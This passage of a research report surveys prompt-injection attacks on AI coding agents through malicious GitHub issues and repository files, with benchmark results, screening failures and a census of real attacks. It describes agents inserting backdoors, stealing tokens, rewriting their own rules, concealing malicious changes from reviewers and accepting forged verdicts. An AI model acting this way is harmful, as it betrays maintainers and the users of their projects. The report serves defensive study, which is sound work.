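SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate, writing the logging weakness into working fixes for 40 of 71 issues, compared with one without the added advice. The study also reports a rate of 62.9% for SWE-Agent with GPT-5 mini, but this counts any of the four weaknesses, including ones the attacker had not requested.

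Agents are routinely asked to add logging, and they often add it while debugging. The models seldom accepted advice to run untrusted input as code, probably because doing so is a well-known mistake. An attacker would therefore do best to choose a weakness that resembles good practice.

The percentages are hard to apply to real projects for two reasons. Peng and colleagues used only bugs that the same agent and model had already fixed without the added advice, so the rates do not cover issues the agent could not solve. They also used a language model, Qwen3-Coder, to judge whether each patch was vulnerable. A log entry harms someone only if it contains private data and the wrong person can read it, which is difficult to tell from a patch and the surrounding code.

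### Why watching or warning the agent did little

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the advice worked by changing how the agent investigated the bug. They recorded the agent's steps on a clean issue, then gave the model the issue with the added advice, followed by the recorded steps, and had it write only the patch. With Kimi K2, the logging attack still succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 54.2% when the agent worked normally. With Qwen3-Coder, the rate rose from 19.0% when the agent worked normally to 25.0% with the replayed steps.

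The researchers attribute this to contamination of the model's stored representation of the conversation, though they did not examine the model's internal activity. A simpler explanation is that the advice was still in the context when the model wrote the patch. Either way, someone monitoring the agent's searches and test runs might have seen nothing wrong until the vulnerable code appeared.

A general warning to avoid risky patterns and keep things secure and private also gave weak protection. It reduced the logging attack's success rate from 54.2% to 43.3% with Kimi K2, and from 19.0% to 17.9% with Qwen3-Coder.

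Newer models may respond better to such warnings. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), a general instruction to follow security best practices substantially improved the standalone server programs that agents wrote with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. But no stranger recommended the unsafe version in that test. An agent given a vague instruction to be careful and a specific request for a log entry may not treat the two as conflicting.

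### Later attacks with more elaborate reports

In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) used a system called SWExploit to rewrite a genuine issue with a false error trace, false requirements and false steps for reproducing the bug. These led the agent to add vulnerable code that ran only when the program received a particular piece of text. Ordinary tests never supplied that text, so they never reached the vulnerable code. SWExploit then checked the agent's patch and improved the issue, repeating this for up to ten rounds.

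Across 12 combinations of agents and models, between 71% and 91% of the patches that fixed the bug were also vulnerable. The 91% comes from an agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash that fixed only 11% of the bugs, so it covers few patches. SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4 is more worrying because it fixed 45% of the bugs, and 87% of those fixes were vulnerable.

The researchers also reran the attack from Peng and colleagues, trying to insert a flaw that let an attacker run system commands, but it rarely worked. They counted an attempt as successful only if other parts of the program called the vulnerable code. Their result is compatible with that of Peng and colleagues, who had most of their success with logging weaknesses and little with more obviously dangerous ones.

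Trad, Chen and colleagues also used fixed reports in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (September 2026). They produced 750 malicious issues from 150 real bugs, developing each one against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and keeping it once the agent inserted the intended weakness. They then gave the issues, unchanged, to an agent running on three other models. It produced a working but vulnerable repair for 54.0% of the issues with MiniMax-M2.5, 52.5% with GPT-5 mini and 48.5% with a DeepSeek model. An attacker can therefore develop issues against one model and have a good chance of success against another.

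Trad and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the 206 issues that had fooled all three models, and it wrote vulnerable fixes for 85.4% of them. The issues therefore easily misled even a model that was much better at programming, though this rate is not comparable with the others because the researchers had selected the most effective issues.

The vulnerabilities in this test would often be hard to exploit. Each one made the program read a command, file path or other value from an environment variable, a setting on the machine where the program runs. An outsider usually cannot change these settings, and someone who can may already have considerable control of the machine. SWExploit's hidden branch is a more practical backdoor because an attacker may be able to send the triggering text through the program's normal input.

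None of these attacks used models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, but newer models still write insecure code even when nobody is trying to make them do so. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) reports that five of six models passed the functional tests on about 90% of 450 programming tasks. The best of the six, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure on only 25% of the tasks. These tasks were designed to expose vulnerabilities, so the rate is a poor guide to everyday bug fixes. Still, a vulnerable patch is weak evidence of an attack, since an agent may have made the mistake on its own.

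### What screening caught

A project can screen the issue before the agent reads it, the patch after the agent writes it, or both. Przymus and colleagues tried several ready-made filters on their 51 reports. Meta's LlamaGuard, which detects harmful requests, flagged none, and its PromptGuard models, which detect prompt injection, flagged three. Chen and colleagues found that a harmful-content filter did no better than guessing on their rewritten issues because, they explain, the issues contain no harmful content.

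A general-purpose model did better when Przymus and colleagues asked it to look for anything suspicious. The best version, which used OpenAI's o4-mini, flagged 24 of the 51 malicious reports, but only six of the 14 meant to undo a security fix. It also flagged three of 100 genuine issues from one project, a rate that maintainers could probably tolerate. A cheaper model flagged 34 of the genuine issues and only 12 of the malicious reports.

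CodeQL flagged none of the 51 finished patches. Copilot's review made a security-related comment on 30, but it hid some of these comments by default as low-confidence, and a person still had to interpret them. The o4-mini filter and Copilot's review together caught 35 of the 51.

In the test by Trad and colleagues, screening models were more accurate when they had more information. Models that read only the issue classified it correctly 62.3% of the time on average, even with guidance on what to look for. When they also had the patch and the results of a code scanner, the average rose to 65.9%, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.8%.

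The researchers examined 600 malicious cases that this combined check missed. In 359, the screening model misclassified the harmful addition as part of a normal repair or feature. In another 161, it looked for an explicit statement of bad intent, which a competent attacker would leave out. It would be more useful for a human or automated reviewer to check whether fixing the reported bug requires each change in the patch.

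### Whether people would be fooled too

A human contributor might also believe a plausible bug report and delete a check, so one could object that these attacks reveal little about agents in particular. Participants at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) agreed that malicious commits are difficult to detect. They relied on human review because they had no dependable automatic method, and noted that a commit can look harmless until it is combined with others.

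Human reviewers also accept flawed work from agents. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that a code scanner found 29 cases of path traversal, the weakness in the recipe example, in accepted pull requests from OpenAI's Codex. The scanner found no problems in the Codex pull requests that maintainers had rejected. Some of its warnings may have been false alarms, but the result gives little reason to expect a reviewer to stop a vulnerable patch.

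Przymus and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by having an experienced developer and a security specialist read all 51 reports. At first glance, the reports seemed plausible and worth acting on. On closer inspection, the two experts thought people could stop most of them, especially those meant to send a machine's private settings to an outside server. They found the requests to undo security fixes less obvious.

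This suggests that an attentive expert would do better than the agent, which wrote a patch for every report. But the experts were looking for problems. The study did not include ordinary developers fixing the same bugs during a normal working day, so it cannot show how often people would have written the vulnerable code.

Even if people were equally easy to fool, agents would change the economics of the attack. Generating one of these reports cost about $0.0003, and having the agent work on it cost $0.87, about 3,000 times as much. An attacker could send different reports to many projects and needs only one to succeed. A human contributor might also ask the reporter why the check was a problem. An assigned agent normally goes straight from the issue to a pull request, so the reviewer is the first person who has to understand the change.

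## How often agents obey malicious issues in tests

A demonstration shows only that an attack can work. To measure how often attacks work, researchers run many of them and report an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's action. The rate depends on what they count as a success and which runs they include in the total.

Which agent looks most vulnerable can depend on whether the rate is calculated over working fixes or over all issues. In the SWExploit test, the agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest rate of vulnerabilities among its working fixes, but it fixed so few bugs that only about 10% of all the issues led to a working but vulnerable patch, compared with about 39% for SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4. The rate among working fixes helps a reviewer decide how far to trust a patch that works, but a project needs the rate across all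 issues to estimate how much harm malicious issues could do.

### Six issues turned into 696

Singh, Yang and Chen (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, tested malicious issues on three commercial coding agents: Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex Desktop. They started from six legitimate issues in two Python projects, SymPy, which does algebra, and requests, which fetches web pages. From these they produced 696 malicious variants, each of which tried to make the agent do one of four things:

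- Install a package that the attacker controls.
- Rewrite the files that contain the agent's own rules, so that it works with fewer restrictions.
- Save a hidden script where the computer will run it again later, for example whenever the developer makes a commit.
- Run a script that starts thousands of threads and overloads the computer.

The instruction appeared in one of six formats: the issue's description, a comment on the issue, an attached PDF, an outside website, a comment in the source code, or an image's alternative text. The researchers ran every variant on six combinations of agent and model, using GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 4,176 runs.

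None of the four actions is quite the same as committing a backdoor. A malicious package runs the attacker's code on the developer's machine, but it reaches the project's users only if the agent also adds it to the dependencies and someone merges the change. The rewritten rules could do more lasting damage to the project because they are often stored in the repository, so later sessions would start with the weaker version.

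### Results by action, product and format

The agents carried out the unsafe action in 66.5% of runs (2,776). Two summaries on a website about OpenAI's Codex tools give the detailed results: *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (July 2026) and *IssueTrojanBench: 79% Attack Success Rate* (September 2026).

| Runs grouped by | Group | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Installing a package | 96.6% |
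| Action | Rewriting the agent's rules | 84.7% |
| Action | Saving a script that runs later | 59.8% |
| Action | Overloading the computer | 24.9% |
| Product | Codex Desktop | 79.2% |
| Product | Cursor | 66.5% |
| Product | Claude Code | 41.1% |
| Format | Image's alternative text | 16.7% |
| Format | Each of the other five | 72.2% |

Developers install packages all the time, so an issue that asks for one looks like ordinary work, unlike an issue that asks the agent to start 10,000 threads. Peng and colleagues likewise had the most success with advice that resembled good practice.

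The summaries give different reasons for why alternative text did so badly. The July summary suggests that the agents distrusted it, while the September summary suggests that software often removed or shortened it before it reached the model. Khan got instructions to Copilot through alternative text until GitHub blocked the method, so the format can work where the product passes the text to the model.

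### Refusals came from the models

In almost all of the 1,400 runs where the attack failed, the model stopped it. According to the September summary, the model explicitly refused in 82.9% of these runs and rejected the instruction in the other 17.1% because it did not trust the source. The summary lists no refusals by the agent software, while Singh and colleagues say that refusals came "almost entirely" from the models. Spotlighting, a way of marking untrusted text that Microsoft uses in its Azure DevOps server, did not prevent the unsafe action in any configuration.

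The ranking of the three products is therefore weak evidence about the products themselves. In Codex Desktop, the attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time with GPT-5.3 Codex and 73.6% with GPT-5.4. In Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, they succeeded 41.1% of the time. The average of these three rates is 66.5%, which is also Cursor's rate. This match would be expected if Cursor ran all three models and each behaved as it did in its maker's product. The September summary lists different combinations, with two models in Cursor and two in Claude Code, but with those combinations the product rates do not add up to 2,776 unsafe runs.

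Agent software can still stop an attack after the model has been fooled if it blocks an action the attack needs. According to the July summary, the researchers did not test Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. By default, Codex CLI has the operating system block network access, so a package download would fail whatever the model decided. The summary predicts much lower attack success rates there but says no independent test has confirmed this. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (October 2026) focuses on whether such security mechanisms protect coding agents.

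### Fewer independent results than runs

The 4,176 runs contain much less information than you would expect from so many. Five of the formats had exactly the same success rate. Moving the instruction around in the text, translating it, putting it in capitals or changing the font size also made no noticeable difference.

Six original issues, four actions and three models make only 72 basic combinations. If the agents obeyed in 52 of these, the success rate would be 72.2%, which matches the rate for the five formats. All the other published rates also match if we assume that each combination always gave the same result in those five formats, whatever the product or presentation, and that alternative text worked only for installing packages and only with the two GPT models. Sonnet 4.6's rate of 41.1% would then mean it obeyed in 11 of 24 combinations. A different choice of six issues could have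 changed the results considerably.

Ye and colleagues found that the words around a command strongly affected whether it worked, but they varied how much the command sounded like the user. The variations here mostly changed the text's position and appearance, so the similar results across them don't necessarily contradict that finding.

Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, an entry in the testing company's catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists further limits. Every run used the same developer request, and the researchers tested particular versions of the three products. Promptfoo warns against treating 66.5% as the rate for real issues or using the results to rank vendors. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks on more recent models, and only a small, fast one complied, in about one case in five.

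### CodeIPI and the value of completed work

*CodeIPI* is much smaller but also checks whether the agent did its job. It is part of Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests built for evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute. It gives an agent 45 bug-fixing tasks. Ten are clean, to show whether the agent refuses harmless work, and 35 contain a payload that tells it to leak data, run a command or change a file that will affect later work. The payload is in the issue's text in ten tasks, a code comment in ten, the README in ten and a configuration file in five.

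Scoring relies mostly on evidence of what the agent did. The test environment contains fake secrets, and a leak counts if one appears in the agent's output. Each command the attacker wants the agent to run includes a unique marker, and the scoring program compares the project's files before and after the run. The agent has no network access, so a leak cannot succeed, but an attempt still counts.

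The results from April 2026 cover five models. The agent's instructions included a warning about injection. Testers can switch this warning off to measure the model without it.

| Model | Payloads obeyed, out of 35 | Payloads in issues obeyed, out of 10 | Bug-fixing tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 5 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 | 73.3% |
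| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | Not reported | 44.4% |

These counts include partial compliance. Sonnet 4.6 resisted nine of the ten payloads in issues. One of Inspect Evals' tables gives 80% because it leaves out a case in which the model recognized the attack and said so. No model did this in any other case, so a developer whose agent resists an attack will usually not learn that someone tried one.

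GPT-4o mini obeyed no more payloads than GPT-4o, but it completed fewer than half of its tasks. A model that struggles to fix a bug may also struggle to carry out an attack, so a low attack success rate is reassuring only if the agent also completed its tasks.

Code comments and issues were the most effective places for a payload overall. Inspect Evals suggests this is because the agent has to read them closely to fix the bug. Each group had ten tasks, though, so one different outcome changes the rate by ten percentage points. The results may also be slightly too favorable because the check for leaked data did not search the results of the agent's tool calls for the fake secrets. Inspect Evals corrected the check five days after publishing the results.

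### RepoGuardBench and small open models

In CodeIPI, the newer model from each vendor resisted attacks better. *RepoGuardBench* found that larger models attempted more of the attacker's actions, but its main experiment tested a very different kind of model, using four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model that developers can run on their own machines. Its 2,340 runs combined repair tasks with harmless stand-ins for attacks, placed in issues, README files, code comments, test logs and the agent's rules files.

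The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), never attempted the attacker's action. It was probably too weak to follow the payload rather than especially cautious. The rate of attempts rose to 22% at 3 billion parameters, 58% at 7 billion and 83% at 14 billion. The trend does not extend to the much larger commercial models, whose developers train them to resist injection.

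*RepoGuardBench* also measures attempted and completed actions separately. With a strict sandbox, which limits what the agent can do to the computer, the attacker's action succeeded in only 2.1% of cases. In most of these cases, a rule file told the agent to delete tests. The sandbox allowed or blocked changes based on each file's location, so it could not detect harmful changes to permitted files. A backdoor in the project's own code would pose the same problem, because an agent fixing a bug needs permission to edit that code.

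### The same attack under different requests

A developer's request can also affect the outcome. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the task they gave the agent but kept the kinds of attack the same. They tested poisoned repository files, not malicious issues. They modified 20 real projects by adding code that stole a planted secret, either in a test file or in the file that controls installation. When they asked for a bug fix or a new feature, they gave the agent a genuine issue.

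The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, in which the agent could act without asking for approval. An attack counted as successful only if the secret reached a server set up to receive it.

| Request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

When asked to run the tests, the agent tended to simply run the poisoned test file, but it was more likely to inspect the installation file when asked to install the project. In axios, a popular JavaScript package, the agent warned about a suspicious installation command but ran a malicious test file without comment. In runs where the agent had read the poisoned file, it warned the user 35.7% of the time when installing a project and 11.3% of the time when running tests.

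Zhu and colleagues also gave the agent security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. The agent then warned users more often, but the rules did not clearly reduce the number of successful attacks, often because the warning came after the malicious code had run. Very short, vague requests slightly reduced the attacks' success rate. In one project, the agent responded to such a request by running two test commands instead of six, and stopped before reaching the payload.

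This matters for issues because a stranger can file a bug report that asks the agent to run a particular test. The attacker would still have to get a malicious test file into the project, or persuade the agent to fetch one, as Orca did by having an issue direct Copilot to a pull request.

### Figures from the vendors

Injection success rates are much lower than 66.5% in the system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, which are reports on the testing of each new model. The agency Digital Applied (2026) reports that attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker could change the payload in response to earlier results, and each scenario allowed 200 attempts.

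An average success rate per attempt can understate the danger from a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 0.41% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance would be lower, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others and the attempts are therefore not independent, but it could still be many times the rate for one attempt.

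VentureBeat reports that when an earlier model, Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without safeguards.

The rise from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 2.09% for Opus 4.8 could mean that Anthropic's models became easier to attack through coding tasks, or that the attacker was stronger or the scenarios were harder. The newest model does not always do best, even within one system card. Anthropic places Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on its coding safety tests. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8, so Mythos Preview presumably did better still. Anthropic has since updated the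 model twice, most recently with Fable 5.2 in November (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)), so the 0.41% does not describe its current model.

In OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 models, indirect prompt injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The malicious text could arrive in emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories or answers from tools, so these averages don't measure how often attacks through issues succeed. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find successful attacks.

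GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Likewise, a 0% success rate for injection attacks in a test does not establish that an agent will resist them elsewhere.

### Which rates can be compared

Two rates are comparable if the researchers used the same attacks, number of attempts, safeguards and definition of success. CodeIPI therefore gives fair evidence that Sonnet 4.6 resisted attacks better than Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's system card gives fair evidence that Fable 5 resisted them better than Opus 4.8 in coding.

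Comparing rates from different tests can be misleading, because even the same model can get very different results. Sonnet 4.6 obeyed 41.1% of the attacks in *IssueTrojanBench* but only 11.4% in CodeIPI, which used different payloads and gave the agent a warning. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's Codex carried out the unsafe action in 73.6% of the runs in *IssueTrojanBench* but leaked the secret in only 8.6% of Zhu and colleagues' bug-fixing runs. The issue in *IssueTrojanBench* told the agent to do something unsafe, whereas the danger in Zhu and colleagues' test was in a file that the agent might never run.

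For the same reason, dividing 66.5% by 0.41% does not show how much safer Fable 5 is than the agents Singh and colleagues tested. Newer models very probably resist better, but the two rates also come from different attacks. Running *IssueTrojanBench* on current models would give a much better comparison.

The rate used should also reflect how many attempts an attacker can make. A stranger cannot easily make 200 attempts on a project where a maintainer has to assign each issue to the agent. The single-attempt rate is closer to the risk for such a project, unless the attacker has already practised on the same agent in their own repository.

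## Attempts found on public GitHub

Benchmarks measure how agents respond to malicious issues, but not how often people post them. In a census from November 2026, Nakibly and Babo of the security company Radware searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on public GitHub for hidden text addressed to an AI. They found 2,281 examples, of which 43 were attacks. The most common goal was to steal secrets such as access tokens, and very few of the attacks were requests for malicious code.

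### How the search worked

The larger of the two collections searched contains the title and description of every public issue and pull request created between June 1 and September 30, 2026, about 95.1 million in all. The smaller one comes from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. It goes back to August 2025 and includes comments and reviews, but its coverage is poor. In August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the larger collection.

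Searching for suspicious phrases worked badly. Nakibly and Babo searched one month of posts for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed the output of AI review tools and anything written by a repository's owner, 123 candidates remained, and 116 were false alarms. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, and in another 29 someone had quoted a payload while reporting or discussing a security flaw. A phrase list also misses payloads that are worded differently or written in another language.

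They therefore searched for hidden text instead of specific wording. Their program extracted HTML comments, discarded the markers that well-known bots leave, and found that 4.9 million items (3.4%) still contained hidden text. A fast language model screened these items for instructions to an AI, and a stronger model checked the ones it flagged, which left 13,141 items.

In 7,890 of those 13,141 items, all of the hidden text came from a template. Many projects have templates for contributors to fill in when they open an issue or pull request, with guidance in HTML comments. GitHub copies the template into every new post, so the guidance looks like something the poster hid there. Nakibly and Babo identified these items by comparing the hidden text with each project's templates, including old versions.

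Reviewers then examined the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They removed false alarms, tests that owners had run on their own projects, markers that apparently no AI reads, and build-pipeline attacks that involved no AI agent. The models had been especially unreliable at recognizing attacks. Of the 1,019 items that the second model labelled as attacks, the reviewers confirmed only 32. They found the other 11 attacks among items that the model put in a milder category.

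Nakibly and Babo count a text as an attack only if it is meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. The other 2,238 texts do not meet this definition. Two thirds of all the findings were messages that projects used to coordinate their own agents, such as a note claiming an issue so that other agents would leave it alone. Most of the rest were instructions to agents about which parts of a pull request not to touch, or to AI reviewers about what language and format to use.

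In ordinary messages from ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers recording that someone had approved a change, that it was ready to merge, or that it had bypassed a check. Anyone who can comment can type the same markers, and an agent that does not check who wrote them might accept a forgery. Nakibly and Babo did not test whether the projects' agents check who wrote a marker, and they found no attack that copied a real one.

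### What the attackers wanted

The 43 attacks amount to about one in every 3.3 million items. The table combines the goals and targets that Nakibly and Babo list for each attack. A triage agent sorts and labels new issues, usually as part of an automated workflow.

| Goal | Triage agent | Build pipeline agent | Code review agent | Any agent that reads the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
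| Get the agent to do a side job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 2 | 19 | 43 |

One attacker tried to steal secrets through a bug report on Google's Gemini CLI project. The visible text described a crash caused by special characters in an access key. In hidden text, the attacker addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by its role, invented a maintenance mode, and told the agent to store an encoded copy of its GitHub token where a later step might print it.

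The forged verdicts were meant to influence triage. In a Microsoft project, a false note claimed that someone had already reviewed the issue and told the triage agent to output the values that would let it through. Where triage decides which issues reach a coding agent, such a note could help a malicious issue get to the agent, though it does not itself put malicious code into the project.

Eleven of the 16 side jobs were copies of one issue, which its author posted in their own repositories. The author required any agent working on the issue to star all of the author's repositories, follow the author's account and copy the project before fixing anything. The victims were the people whose agents took on the work.

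Nakibly and Babo describe only one side job that asked for malicious code, and they do not say what the other four were. So at least one attack, and probably no more than five, sought malicious code. The first model's instructions listed inserting a backdoor as a possible goal, so the low number is not due to a failure to look for such attacks.

Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that a payload worked, and several targeted projects that pay for reports of security flaws. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets. The attackers' accounts were mostly well established, and those that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years.

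Attackers also chose their targets with some care. Nineteen of the attacks were on projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and nine named the target agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up. The one-in-3.3-million rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to a prominent project that lets an agent read every new issue.

### The Kings_Herald request

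The attack most like the laboratory demonstrations was in Kings_Herald, a small game bot for the chat service Discord. Users ask the bot for new features, the bot posts their requests as GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent implement them. A user may therefore never have to visit GitHub to make a request.

On September 10, 2026, the bot posted a request for a new command. Hidden text in the request asked for the command to give the requester a million points whenever anyone used it. The text told the agent to keep this secret during review, saying it was a surprise, and suggested encoding the requester's name to make it unreadable in the code.

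Trail of Bits had also told Copilot to hide the malicious part of its work from reviewers, but used a fake conversation and a story about a security check. The Kings_Herald request was written as an ordinary feature request without either, and would work if the agent treated everything in it as part of the specification.

This attempt could have done much less harm than the Trail of Bits attack, which would have given the attacker control of a server. The project had no stars on GitHub, the reward was points in a game, and the request may have been a joke. But an attacker could use the same kind of request to try to get a discount in a shop or extra permissions on a website. Nakibly and Babo do not report whether the agent wrote the code or whether the owner noticed the hidden part.

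The Kings_Herald case also shows a problem with one of their recommendations, which is to remove hidden text written by outsiders but keep hidden text from a project's own members and bots. The project's own bot passed on the outsider's words, so a filter that checked only which account posted the issue could have let the request through.

### Replaying the 43 attacks

Nakibly and Babo gave each attack to five models to estimate whether it could work. Each model played the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, and could ask to run a command, read a file, add labels or post a comment. The tools were mock-ups that recorded the model's requests without carrying them out. Each model responded once to the original version of each attack and once to a copy without HTML comments, for a total of 430 runs.

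An attack counted as successful only if the model requested the attacker's action when it could read the hidden text and did not request it when the text was missing. The table shows the results with the hidden text present.

| Model | Attacks obeyed, out of 43 | Runs with no answer | Runs in which the model pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
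| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out 19% of the attacks, one of them only in part. It followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of these eight attacks targeted triage agents. This is worrying because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

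No model obeyed any attack once the HTML comments were removed. Opus gave no answer to half of the original items, which would have protected the maintainer from the attack but left the work undone. It also failed to answer six of the copies without hidden text, apparently because of something in the visible text.

A model that scores zero in this test may still be vulnerable. If a model had a 2% chance of obeying each attack, and the attempts were independent, it would obey none of the 43 about 42% of the time. The test also covers less variety than 43 distinct attacks would, because 11 of them are the same issue.

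The replay is even weaker evidence about whether models would insert malicious code. None of the five models carried out the Kings_Herald request, but they had no tool for editing files and could respond only once. A coding agent would normally read the existing program before adding a command to it, so the test could have missed a model that would have written the concealed reward a few steps later.

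### Why the benchmark rates are higher

The agents in *IssueTrojanBench* carried out the unsafe action in 66.5% of runs, far more often than the models in the replay. The attacks, models and agents' tasks all differed, so the two results don't conflict.

The benchmark's agents had to fix the issue, and some of the unsafe actions, such as installing a package, could look like part of the fix. Some of the real attackers told a triage agent to print its access tokens, which is unrelated to labelling a bug report. The benchmark also ran agents through whole tasks in commercial products, whereas the replay tested a single response and used newer models.

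Zhu and colleagues found that the task affected the attack's success rate with other models as well as GPT-5.4. Under the same type of attack, Codex with GPT-5.5 leaked a secret in 45.0% of runs when they asked it to run the tests, but in 15.0% when they asked it to fix a bug. For Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 12.5% and 2.6%.

The census's figure of one attack per 3.3 million items measures how often people posted attacks. An attack can be rare but still very likely to work on the project that receives it.

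### Attacks the census would have missed

The census covers only hidden text in public projects. It excludes source code, commit messages and the files that hold an agent's rules, and it includes only a small share of comments. Its models may also have missed some attacks that no person then reviewed.

These gaps matter for malicious code because the search would have missed most of the laboratory methods for inserting it. Trail of Bits hid its payload in a picture element rather than an HTML comment. Khan added instructions only after a maintainer had assigned the issue and restored the original text a few seconds later, so a search would have had to collect the issue in that interval. The false bug reports that led agents to remove security checks contained no hidden text. A careful attacker who had read this research could be active on GitHub without appearing among the 43.

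When Nakibly and Babo checked on November 10, 2026, the hidden text was still intact in 34 of the 43 attacks they had found. Only one of the targeted projects had deleted the post. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but closing an issue leaves the text in place for any agent that reads it later.

There is no clear evidence that attacks on GitHub are becoming more common. The complete collection contains 15 attempts from June, five from July, eight from August and four from September. The June figure includes the 11 copies of one issue. On the wider web, Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though most of what it found was unsophisticated.

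### Whether any attack has succeeded

No public report up to early December 2026 appears to confirm that an outsider's issue has led a coding agent to commit malicious code outside a build pipeline. The census does not show whether this has happened, because Nakibly and Babo recorded what people posted, not what the projects' agents did in response.

Two reports from October 2026 describe cases that partly resemble these attacks. The first concerns a campaign that used issues but did not target AI agents. According to *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026), someone sent at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on September 1. Each contained a hidden command that would run if a project's workflow pasted the text directly into its own commands. Radware found evidence that this happened in two cases,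 but could not tell whether the attacker had changed any code.

The second was a real attempt to misuse a coding agent, but it did not involve an issue. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) describes how the company Forever Security found a planted file in a customer's Downloads folder, with instructions for the customer's coding agent to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says that it stopped the agent before any of the code ran, and that it could not determine how the file got there.

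The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that none has happened. An attack that steals a token may leave a trace on an outside server or in a log, but a backdoor that an agent wrote can look like an accidental bug. To recognize it as an attack, someone would have to find the flaw, trace it to the agent's session and read the raw text of the issue, which the attacker may have edited by then.

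## Which conditions each attack needed and which ones the fixes removed

An attack fails if any of its preconditions is missing, so the value of a fix depends on how many attacks need the condition it removes. The table compares ten of the demonstrations.

| Demonstration | What the attacker wrote | Human step needed first | Agent's access | Hidden text? | Merge needed for harm? | How far it got |
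|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab Duo's package suggestion | Merge request description | A user asked Duo for a review | Same as the user's | Yes | No, but a developer had to install the package | Recommendation in a reply |
| Copilot Chat's package suggestion (CamoLeak) | Pull request description | A user asked about the pull request | Same as the user's | Yes | No, but a developer had to install the package | Recommendation in a reply |
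| PR-Agent's quick actions | Comment | None | PR-Agent's token | No | No | Approval of a merge request, no malicious code |
| Backdoored lock file | Issue | A maintainer assigned it to Copilot | One branch of one repository | Yes | Yes, followed by a deployment | Pull request |
| Issue rewritten after assignment | Issue, edited later | A maintainer assigned it to Copilot | One branch of one repository | In a link's address, added after the maintainer's check | No | Workflow on a branch, able to run with the project's secrets |
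| Pacman issue read through MCP | Issue | The owner asked about open issues and allowed the tool calls | All the owner's repositories | No | No | Private data in a public pull request, no malicious code |
| VS Code settings change | Issue | A developer asked about the issue | The developer's computer | No | No | Program launched on that computer |
| RoguePilot | Issue and pull request | A developer opened a Codespace from the issue | One repository, usually with write access | Yes | No | Stolen token, no commit |
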